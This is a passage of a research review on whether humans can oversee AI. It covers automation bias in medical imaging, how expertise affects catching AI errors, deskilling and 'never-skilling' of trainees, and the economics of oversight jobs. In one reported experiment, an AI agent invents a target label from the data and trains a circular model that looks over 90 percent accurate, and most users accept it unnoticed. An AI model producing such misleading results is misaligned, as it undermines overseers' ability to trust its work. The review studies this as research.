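It is also unclear how much these changes affect patients' health. According to the same 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that detection software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, partly because many of the extra adenomas it finds are tiny. If finding these tiny adenomas prevents few cancers, missing them when doctors work without AI would lead to few additional cancers.

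Researchers can't easily test in a living patient whether a doctor notices the AI's errors. Stored images make this much easier, and researchers have run such experiments with mammograms.

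## Are more expert overseers better at catching AI errors?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had prepared themselves. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to classify breast images and decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

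When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the very experienced 45.5 percent. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

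Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it overestimated the danger. Experienced radiologists therefore did better partly because they resisted false alarms, which is a different skill from finding a cancer the AI missed.

These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. An inexperienced radiologist might have misjudged many of the 12 cases anyway. The very experienced group also had only five members.

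The error rate was also unrealistically high. The system was wrong in 30 percent of the 40 test cases, so radiologists who noticed a few bad suggestions had good reason to distrust the rest. Because of the prevalence effect, very experienced radiologists might do worse than 45 percent in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. The researchers also planted the errors, which may not resemble the mistakes of real software. Real mistakes might occur mostly in images that people also find hard, or they might be so odd that an expert would spot them at once.

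A later study used mistakes that a commercial AI had actually made. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases alone, then assessed cases with the software six weeks later. The software had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71 percent of these alone but only 39 percent with the software, so readers missed cancers they were capable of finding. Readers did better with the software on healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39 percent of them, compared with 21 percent alone.

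Eye-tracking cameras recorded only a small change in how often readers fixated on a point in cases with missed cancers, from 0.47 to 0.44 times per second. Perhaps they looked almost as carefully but judged what they saw differently. However, the rate is an average for the whole case, so they could still have failed to look at the cancer itself. The results combine all ten readers, so they can't show whether experience helped.

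### Novices and experts facing the same wrong advice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, compared how people with different levels of experience performed with and without advice. In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, an acute infection or fluid. They then saw the same photographs again with suggestions from a fictitious AI, which was right about 18 and wrong about 3.

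On those three images, accuracy fell from 35 to 17 percent among the students and from 56 to 36 percent among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. The doctors' final accuracy was about twice the students', but it had fallen slightly more, by 20 percentage points compared with 18.

Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They base this on an index, the number of correct diagnoses people abandoned after wrong advice divided by the number they kept, and they count only values above 1 as misleading. Participants as a whole abandoned 174 and kept 148, which gives an index of 1.2. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, but that still means they abandoned nine correct diagnoses for every ten they kept, or nearly half. The students scored 1.4, which means they abandoned almost 60 percent.

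Some of this was ordinary inconsistency. Even when the AI agreed with a correct diagnosis, participants switched to a wrong one 9 percent of the time. Inconsistency might have been more common on the three images with wrong advice, which were harder than the rest, but it is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

Experience protected doctors against AI errors much more in a test by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training to be specialists) read 15 written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a badly wrong one, and each resident saw only one. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77 percent of cases with reasonable estimates, but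 in only 45 percent with wrong ones. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, went from 91 to 89 percent.

The residents resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists did, most likely because the residents read descriptions and never had to interpret an image. If a report describes a lump with typical signs of cancer, someone who knows those signs can see that a low risk estimate must be wrong. On a mammogram, the radiologist must first decide what the signs are, and the AI's suggestion can influence that decision. Expertise probably protects people best when the evidence against the AI is clear to anyone who understands it.

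Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even sharper contrast among 21 clinicians who decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. When the AI was wrong, trainees were right in none of 4 decisions and fully trained clinicians in 4 of 6. The groups' responses to right and wrong advice differed by a statistically significant amount, but the result for wrong advice comes from only 10 decisions about two children. The researchers also accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying that the child had autism. With these limitations, the study adds very little to the other evidence.

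### Noticing an error and acting on it

An overseer who suspects an error must also act on that suspicion. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each, with an AI recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. The participants rejected 16 percent of the correct recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones. Many apparently had some doubt about a recommendation but accepted it anyway.

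In the *EduPanel* study, experts rated each teaching video alone before they saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. They seldom did, revising 21 percent of their ratings when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17 percent when it was correct. Keeping their own rating was often the right response to a planted error, but it also meant that they made little use of the AI's good ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors, but no novices checked those errors, so we can't tell how much expertise helped.

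### When experts reject good advice

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with the help of a GPT-4 label that was right 80 percent of the time. Rejecting correct labels hurt performance more than rejecting wrong ones helped.

When participants saw only the label, tutors rejected 34 percent of the wrong labels, compared with 24.5 percent for laypeople. But tutors also rejected 21 percent of the correct labels, compared with 13 percent for laypeople. In a typical set of 20 labels, a tutor corrected 1.4 of the AI's 4 errors but rejected 3.3 of its 16 correct answers. Tutors were 70 percent accurate overall and laypeople 74 percent. Both groups would have done better by accepting every label, which would have made them 80 percent accurate.

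Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4 for both tutors and laypeople. The tutors caught more errors only because they disagreed with the AI more readily. They weren't better at the task without AI either, scoring 69.6 percent to the laypeople's 71.4 percent. Both groups had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have been the only relevant expertise either had. The study is therefore better evidence about people with a professional title than about people with more skill.

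Confidence could explain why the tutors disagreed more. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review research on advice and conclude that experts discount it mainly because they believe in their own competence, justified or not. In their own experiment on personal finance, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less and less of an AI's advice, even though all of it was appropriate. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with the participants' own opinions.

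Dermatology professionals also seem to have been hard to persuade. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), they kept a correct judgement about 85 percent of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, but switched only 10 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. For non-experts judging art, the figures were 67 and 31 percent. The tasks differed too much to attribute the contrast to expertise alone.

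More skilled people aren't necessarily this stubborn. In the eardrum study, the most experienced doctors replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's correct one about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 48 percent for students. The experienced doctors were better at recognising both good and bad advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists also did at least as well as the others when the suggestion was correct. So people seem to reject good advice mainly when their confidence exceeds their skill at the particular judgement.

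### When the AI is more accurate than its overseer

Even a skilled overseer can make a very accurate system worse. Suppose that an AI is right in a share a of cases. The overseer turns a share h of its errors into right answers, and a share f of its right answers into errors. Their combined accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

and this is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

a < h / (h + f)

An AI that is right 90 percent of the time gives nine correct answers for every error. To raise the AI's accuracy, an overseer must be more than nine times as likely to fix a given error as to spoil a given correct answer. The same calculation gives a rough level of AI accuracy for each group in the experiments, above which the group would make the results less accurate.

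| Task and group | Right when the AI was wrong (h) | Wrong when the AI was right (f) | Highest AI accuracy the group could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 49% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 72% |
| Eardrums, medical students | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Eardrums, 11 or more years | 36% | 13% | 73% |
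| Written breast cases, early-stage residents | 45.3% | 22.7% | 67% |
| Written breast cases, advanced residents | 89.3% | 9.3% | 91% |
| Praise, laypeople | 24.5% | 13.4% | 65% |
| Praise, tutors | 34.0% | 20.6% | 62% |

In all three medical tasks, experience raised the limit by more than 20 percentage points. But only the advanced residents could have improved an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, and they were working from written findings. The most experienced doctors using the fictitious eardrum AI were right 80 percent of the time, less often than the AI itself, which was right 86 percent of the time.

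The limits would change in practice. People who know a system is good probably overrule it less, which would reduce both h and f. The formula also treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, which they rarely are in medicine.

Overseers can also do more than choose between the AI's answer and their own. A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can ask a colleague or order another scan. If her doubt is mistaken, the check wastes time and money but doesn't produce a wrong diagnosis. Someone less accurate than the AI might be very useful in this role, provided she doubts its errors more often than its correct answers and the extra checks are affordable.

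Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 74 percent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the gap may well be wider now.

Combining doctors with AI may still be a good idea. Experiments full of wrong suggestions show how people respond to errors, but they can't show whether AI assistance does more good than harm. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Both groups included radiologists, so the trial doesn't show how much they added to what the AI would have found alone.

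### When people and AI make different mistakes

An overseer can catch more of an AI's errors when they are ones that people rarely make. A radiologist's review adds nothing if the AI is wrong only about images that also baffle the radiologist. But the radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that humans would not.

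In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the humans' and the AI's errors did differ. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in X-rays of 48 children with brittle bone disease, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI. Alone, the AI classified 75 percent of examinations correctly and the radiologists 83 percent. With the AI's help, the radiologists reached 91 percent. They tended to see fractures that weren't there, while the AI more often missed real ones, so its output led them to drop some of their false alarms.

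The researchers counted 86 disagreements between the AI and at least five of the seven radiologists reading alone. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, so they had the knowledge to correct the AI, but this doesn't show that they used it once they saw the AI's output. On the second reading, each radiologist withdrew an average of 35 fracture marks in line with the AI, 16 of which had been correct. The average number of fractures missed rose from 41 to 47 out of 206. Overall accuracy still improved, partly because the radiologists reported fewer fractures. No group read the images twice without AI, so some of the change may also have come from practice.

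People can also add information that the AI doesn't have. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A radiologist who reads an image less accurately than the AI may still know something about the patient that makes the AI's answer implausible.

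But overseers may all have the same gap in their knowledge. One video in the *EduPanel* study explained meiosis, a form of cell division, and placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video alone. One wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts had teaching experience but apparently didn't know enough about meiosis, so they would probably have missed the same mistake if the AI had made it.

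### Knowing the subject and knowing the software

The fracture software had been about 90 percent accurate in earlier tests on adults. Pauling and colleagues think it did worse in their study because it was not trained for children with brittle bones. A radiologist who knew this would not be much reassured if the software did not flag a suspicious line on such a child's X-ray.

None of these experiments directly compared knowledge of the subject with knowledge of the software. Most also gave participants little chance to learn how the AI failed. Hedman and colleagues told people nothing about the fictitious system's strengths and weaknesses, and planted errors may have no pattern to discover. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, but the cases covered many common complaints and the researchers had made up the errors. An experienced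 radiologist who has worked with one product for a year might therefore catch more of its mistakes than these studies suggest, though she might also have come to trust it too much.

General education about AI doesn't seem to be enough for overseers to catch its errors. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. A doctor can know that language models make mistakes without knowing which patients the model is likely to get wrong.

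The evidence supports the claim that overseeing medical AI requires expertise, as long as "expertise" means skill at the particular judgement the AI is making. In each of the larger medical comparisons, less experienced people did worse when the AI was wrong, often much worse. These comparisons do not prove that experience caused the difference, because people who stay in a specialty may differ from beginners in other ways. The tutoring study suggests that job titles can be a poor substitute for measured skill. Expertise is also not sufficient, since experienced doctors abandoned many diagnoses they had got right on their own.

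The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had also learned to read mammograms long before today's AI could suggest an answer, an advantage future overseers may not have.

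## Can people learn to oversee work they have never done themselves?

An endoscopist whose detection skill has declined can practise until it recovers, but a trainee who has used AI from the first day may have no earlier skill to refresh. Bainbridge feared that later generations of plant operators would be in the same position. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) explains how never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, might happen in medicine. Doctors build up mental summaries of how each disease usually presents, partly by working out what separates it from similar ones. If AI makes those distinctions for them whenever a case is unfamiliar, they may never form the summaries. Greengrass expects the risk to be greatest in ambiguous cases, because doctors may get the most help with those. Trainees might also learn the AI's mistakes as if they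 were correct, which Greengrass calls mis-skilling.

Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a never-skilled doctor has no past results without AI for a hospital to compare against, and her work with AI may look excellent. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees using detection software at an Austrian hospital found adenomas in 42.9 percent of colonoscopies, about the same as experts using it (39.8 percent). Trainees who had worked there before the software arrived found them in 21.5 percent. The software evidently helped beginners, but the comparison can't show what they would find with it switched off. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores with AI were systematically higher than their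 later scores without it.

To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who learned with AI and similar people who learned without it, and test both groups unaided.

### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, compared programmers working with and without AI on a library new to them. All 52 used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4o chat assistant that was able to write complete, correct solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then code that retrieved records and handled any that were missing. The programmers then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

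Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the group without AI. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but this difference could be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

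The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. So the AI group fell furthest behind in a skill that overseers of AI-written code particularly need. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and some of the errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance to break down the results by question type.

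The AI group's average also does not show how very differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
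| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the average for the group without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33 percent. So using AI didn't prevent people from learning. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more curious programmers to begin with. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost.

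Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The trial therefore tested whether experienced people learn a new tool. A complete beginner might lose more because they have less to build on. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and none of them had to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave less for the programmer to do.

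People who use AI may learn less partly because they finish sooner. This could explain part of the result in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), where students with AI worked on one task for 5.9 minutes and students without it for 11.4. In a later test, 12 of the 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of the 26 who hadn't. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the total times were similar, but the AI group spent much less of that time writing code.

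### Who does the thinking

Other trials suggest that the effect on learning depends on what the AI provides. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews one with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, 968 people improved substantially at empathic communication when they practised with an AI that evaluated their attempts and guided them.

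Fan concludes that results range from clearly negative to clearly positive and seem to depend on how much of the thinking the learner does. No trial in the review randomly assigned people to do more or less of the thinking, so this remains a well-supported guess. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) found a similar pattern in the records of 10,419 competitive programmers. Signs of AI use during practice were associated with smaller skill gains among those who seemed to use it in place of practice, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice. Yao inferred AI use from behaviour such as solving more problems on the first attempt.

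Someone whose job is to approve an AI's drafts sees the answer without first attempting the work, as the students with the ordinary tutor could. If Fan is right, a trainee who starts in such a job will learn the underlying work poorly unless someone arranges for them to attempt it themselves.

### Trainee doctors taught with AI

Some doctors who trained with AI have later done better at unaided work than doctors who trained without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had trained with detection software and three without. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided procedures after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others.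 They also found more sessile polyps, which have no stalk (12.5 percent against 7.1).

The AI-trained doctors took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, a minute longer than the others, although 38 percent of the withdrawal times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts had taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more closely.

The difference is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it seem, because the researchers used past records, did not randomly assign doctors to a form of training, and had only three doctors in each group. Earlier research they cite found adenoma detection rates from 14 to 36 percent among trainees, so one or two naturally careful doctors could have produced the whole gap. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while they had the software but showed no clear gain after losing it.

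Controlled studies of radiology residents also favour AI as a teaching aid. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised study of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 out of 100, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In a larger, 18-month trial of thyroid ultrasound at several hospitals, residents trained with AI assistance became more accurate than those trained conventionally.

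These results are encouraging for hospitals that are short of teachers. But they don't show that people can learn to oversee a task without doing it, because the trainees did the task themselves.

### Experts and novices with the same agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising work they may not have known how to do. They gave 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave their jobs. The researchers classed 8 participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their data-science skills and experience.

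The data did not record who had left the company, a fact given in the instructions. Without human intervention, the agent would make up a "left the company" label from some of the measurements and then train a model to predict that label from the same measurements. The model appeared to be more than 90 percent accurate, but it had only learned the rule the agent used to create the label.

Experts more often explored the data, broke the problem into steps and told the agent which method to use, while novices more often pasted in the whole assignment and accepted what came back. All four people who challenged the agent's choices when reviewing its work were experts. Two novices had AI check the work instead. One asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements, and the other had agents critique each other. Both ended up with a complete report without noticing that the model was circular.

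On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51 percent on average and novices 22 percent. Three experts, however, scored zero after leaving most of the work to the agent. One of them had handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result, so had no chance to use their expertise to judge it.

The seven people who understood their work best had completed 30 percent of the assignment, compared with 76 percent for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. The time limit must have made it harder to both understand and finish the work, since the company had given job applicants several days for the same assignment. But slowing down wasn't enough for a novice to understand the work. One designer spent the session asking the agent good conceptual questions, finished almost nothing and afterwards couldn't recall the specifics.

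Experts were also bad at catching the hidden flaw. Of the 15 people who produced a working model, 11, including four experts, built a circular one without noticing. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists.

The participants then reviewed another flawed analysis without AI. Most caught errors that were plain from the text, such as a decision to exclude everyone who didn't use the product under study. Nobody noticed that one passage explained what a negative relationship would mean when the reported correlation was −0.005, practically zero. Spotting this takes very little knowledge of data science, but it does require the habit of comparing each claim with the number behind it. Even the experts apparently lacked that habit or didn't use it.

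Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses because their sample was small and came from one company. Still, the two kinds of mistake may need different remedies. A short course might teach people to compare claims with evidence, but recognising a circular model requires understanding how such models work, which is part of the skill of building them.

### Could someone teach checking directly?

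The closest thing to a lesson in checking comes from Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*. They randomly assigned 52 ultrasound residents at a Chinese hospital to one of two 90-minute classes on judging the cancer risk of thyroid nodules. In one class, an AI had rated each image of a nodule separately, and its ratings of the same nodule sometimes differed. Using these differences as prompts, the instructor had residents compare the images, work out why the AI might have rated them differently, choose the most representative one and justify a final rating. The other class discussed the same cases in the usual way.

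Both groups started at about 11.5 correct out of 20. Right after the class, residents who had studied the disagreements scored 14.2 without AI, compared with 12.5 for the others. Four weeks later the scores were 12.5 and 11.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group had also received extra guidance on comparing images, so the AI's disagreements may not have caused the gain. The main test measured how well residents rated nodules, not how many AI errors they could catch. The trial shows that an AI's inconsistencies can make good teaching material for people who already know the basics, at least briefly.

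The basics of a field may be hard to skip. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 example cases. Radiology residents' accuracy rose from 69.9 to 74.2 percent, while readers from other departments did not improve significantly. Narrower judgements may be easier to teach. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes medical students who became better at identifying hip fractures after training on 100 cases with AI. Another group, who trained on only 15 chest X-rays and had to look for many different problems, did no better than students without AI.

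Beginners can also resist an AI's largest errors. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents, half of them in their first year, scored lung damage from 0 to 18 with an AI's help. Their errors grew roughly in step with the AI's when it was wrong by two or three points, but they largely stopped following it when it was wrong by more than three.

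I think people can probably learn to catch obvious or recurring errors without years of doing the work. To catch subtle errors they haven't been warned about, the evidence suggests they need much of the skill used to do the work itself. But doing the work may not be the only way to acquire that skill. If Shen and Tamkin are right that programmers learned to debug by encountering errors, a course built around errors made by other people or an AI might teach some of the same things faster. However, those programmers were fixing their own code and knew what they had meant it to do.

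An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning beginners to two courses of equal length. One group would learn to do the task by hand, with feedback. The other would judge AI outputs, some of them wrong, and be told about any error after each one. Some weeks later, both groups would check new outputs from a real system. Errors would be about as rare as they are at work, and some would be of a kind that neither course had covered. The researchers would compare the sensitivity (d′) of the two groups and of experienced practitioners. They would also test everyone on the task without AI, in case the second group had learned to do it by checking.

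None of the studies above makes this comparison. If the checkers did as well as the doers on familiar errors but worse on new ones, a hospital could use checkers for narrow, well-understood systems but would still need doctors to back them up. If the checkers did as well on both, the case for making every overseer learn to do the task themselves would be much weaker.

Even then, a profession could not train all its members this way, because somebody has to know which practice outputs are wrong. Biopsies and later outcomes can supply some of the answers, but in Fu and colleagues' trial, two senior specialists had to rate every test case themselves before anyone could mark the residents' work.

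## Do employers and laws treat oversight as skilled work?

Teaching every overseer to do the underlying work is expensive. An organisation will probably pay for it only if it regards oversight as skilled work or if the law requires the training. Recognised skill, meaning the skill that employers pay for or the law requires, can differ greatly from the skill the job needs.

### Skill and machines before AI

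People argued about whether machines make work more or less skilled long before they oversaw AI. James Bright of Harvard Business School studied automated factories and concluded in 1958 that mechanisation first raises the skill a job requires and later lowers it. A worker who moves from hand tools to a powered machine has more to learn, but one who watches a self-adjusting machine may have less.

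Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer and former metalworker, argued in 1974 that managers use machines to take control away from workers, and that workers lose their skill along with their autonomy. He saw only decline, describing an "incessant lowering of the working class as a whole" (quoted in Adler, 1990, *Marx, Machines, and Skill*).

In his article, Adler mainly argues that Marx himself may have expected skill to rise, but he also collects evidence against Braverman. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the research and found no study showing a long-run fall in the skill content of individual occupations. Adler also estimated that the average American job required the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling in 1900 and 11.2 in 1970. He gave each type of job the same score in both years, so the rise reflects people moving into more skilled jobs, such as from labouring to professional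 work, and doesn't show that machines made any particular job more demanding.

A 1967 survey comes closer to showing that. Among 170 American workers who had kept the same job for five years while their machines changed, 53 percent said the job now required more skill and 7 percent said less. As Bainbridge would have expected, 31 percent also said errors had become more serious, while 11 percent said less serious. But Adler concedes that the survey probably exaggerates the gain in skill. Employers are more likely to replace workers whose jobs have become simpler, and this group excluded people who had lost their jobs.

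Adler suggests that automation tends to raise the skill workers need because engineers solve the easier problems first, such as moving materials, and leave people the functions that are harder to automate. He allows for exceptions, such as automated systems that still needed low-skilled workers to feed them parts or data because recognising objects by sight was easy for people but hard for machines.

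AI now drafts X-ray reports and writes software, whereas in 1990 Adler could say that intellectual, social and creative work was well beyond the most advanced technology. An employer can therefore automate the expert part of a job and leave the simple part to a person. This makes Adler's reason for expecting skill to rise much weaker for AI than it was for factory machines.

Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, compared more and less mechanised industries using 1980 census data on 20.3 million American manufacturing workers. Jobs in the more mechanised industries demanded more of some abilities and less of others. To combine these differences, they weighted each ability by how much it raised pay, and found a slight overall increase in skill. They point out that earlier researchers, including Bright, had no such method and so could not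 draw an overall conclusion.

But pay is an imperfect measure of skill, even though Adler and Borys adjusted for other influences on it. Adler discusses Marx's prediction that office workers' wages would fall while their abilities increased, because public schooling had made those abilities common. Overseers' pay could also fall if thousands of people learn to check an AI's work, even if the job becomes no easier.

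### Which tasks the machine takes

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) present a model that predicts when automation will raise or lower the skill that employers pay for. Each task requires a certain level of expertise, and only workers with at least that level can do it. The model also assumes that workers must do all the tasks in their occupation that machines don't do, because splitting them up is often impractical. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

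If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the harder ones and produce more. Autor and Thompson predict that their pay will rise and that fewer people will work in the occupation, because fewer have the expertise it now demands. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, they predict that employment will rise and pay will fall, because people without that expertise can enter the occupation. These changes in pay and employment are relative to the economy-wide average.

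They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but still handled problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and still did the counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | US workers, 1980 | US workers, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
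|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose 39 percent while their number fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13 percent while their number nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks lost and added. Relative to other occupations, pay tended to fall where expert tasks had been lost or inexpert ones added, and to rise where inexpert tasks had been lost or expert ones added. Employment moved in the opposite direction to pay.

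Occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them, regardless of whether the expertise they required rose or fell. A job can therefore lose tasks to a machine and still pay better.

To isolate the effect of automation, Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks from 1977 were removed. The calculated changes predicted later changes in pay, which makes it less likely that the descriptions changed only because pay had.

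The evidence is weaker on why employment fell in occupations that became more expert. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them, a possibility they exclude by assumption in their model. A shortage of qualified people is also a puzzling explanation when the only change is that easy tasks have gone, because anyone who could do the whole old job can still do the hard part. In the terms used for overseers, the used skill rises because workers spend more of the day on difficult work, but the required skill may stay the same.

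Their measure of expertise also suits some tasks better than others, because it rates a task as expert if its description contains uncommon words from a particular field. A task described as "review the report for errors" would probably score low, even if it requires a lot of knowledge.

### Two oversight jobs

Autor and Thompson didn't study people who oversee AI, so applying their model to oversight is an inference. Suppose a hospital lets an AI report on all the X-rays it classifies as clearly normal, and a radiologist reads only the doubtful ones. This removes the easy work and leaves the expert work. The model predicts that radiologists at such hospitals will be better paid but fewer in number than they would have been without the AI.

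Suppose an official at a benefits agency used to judge whether claimants were fit to work. Now an AI makes that judgement, and the official confirms that the documents are attached and approves the result. Many more people could do the remaining work, so the model predicts lower pay and easier entry to the job.

But the agency may also describe the official as the AI's overseer, who is supposed to notice when its judgement is wrong. The model doesn't allow for this role, because it assumes that nobody needs expertise in a task once a machine can do it. Oversight is useful precisely when that assumption is false, because the overseer has to know enough to reject the machine's judgement.

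One way to fit oversight into the model is to treat checking as a new task, which raises pay if it is expert work and lowers pay if it isn't. The agency's managers may not know which it is, because they see the official approving claims but seldom see the errors that a more skilled person would have caught. If they hire cheaper staff, they are treating the work as less skilled even though it requires as much skill as before.

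Such a saving would often reduce accuracy, judging by how less experienced people handled wrong advice in the medical experiments. Lower pay could be reasonable if the AI's errors were easy to spot, or if an expert had written a reliable test that anyone could run.

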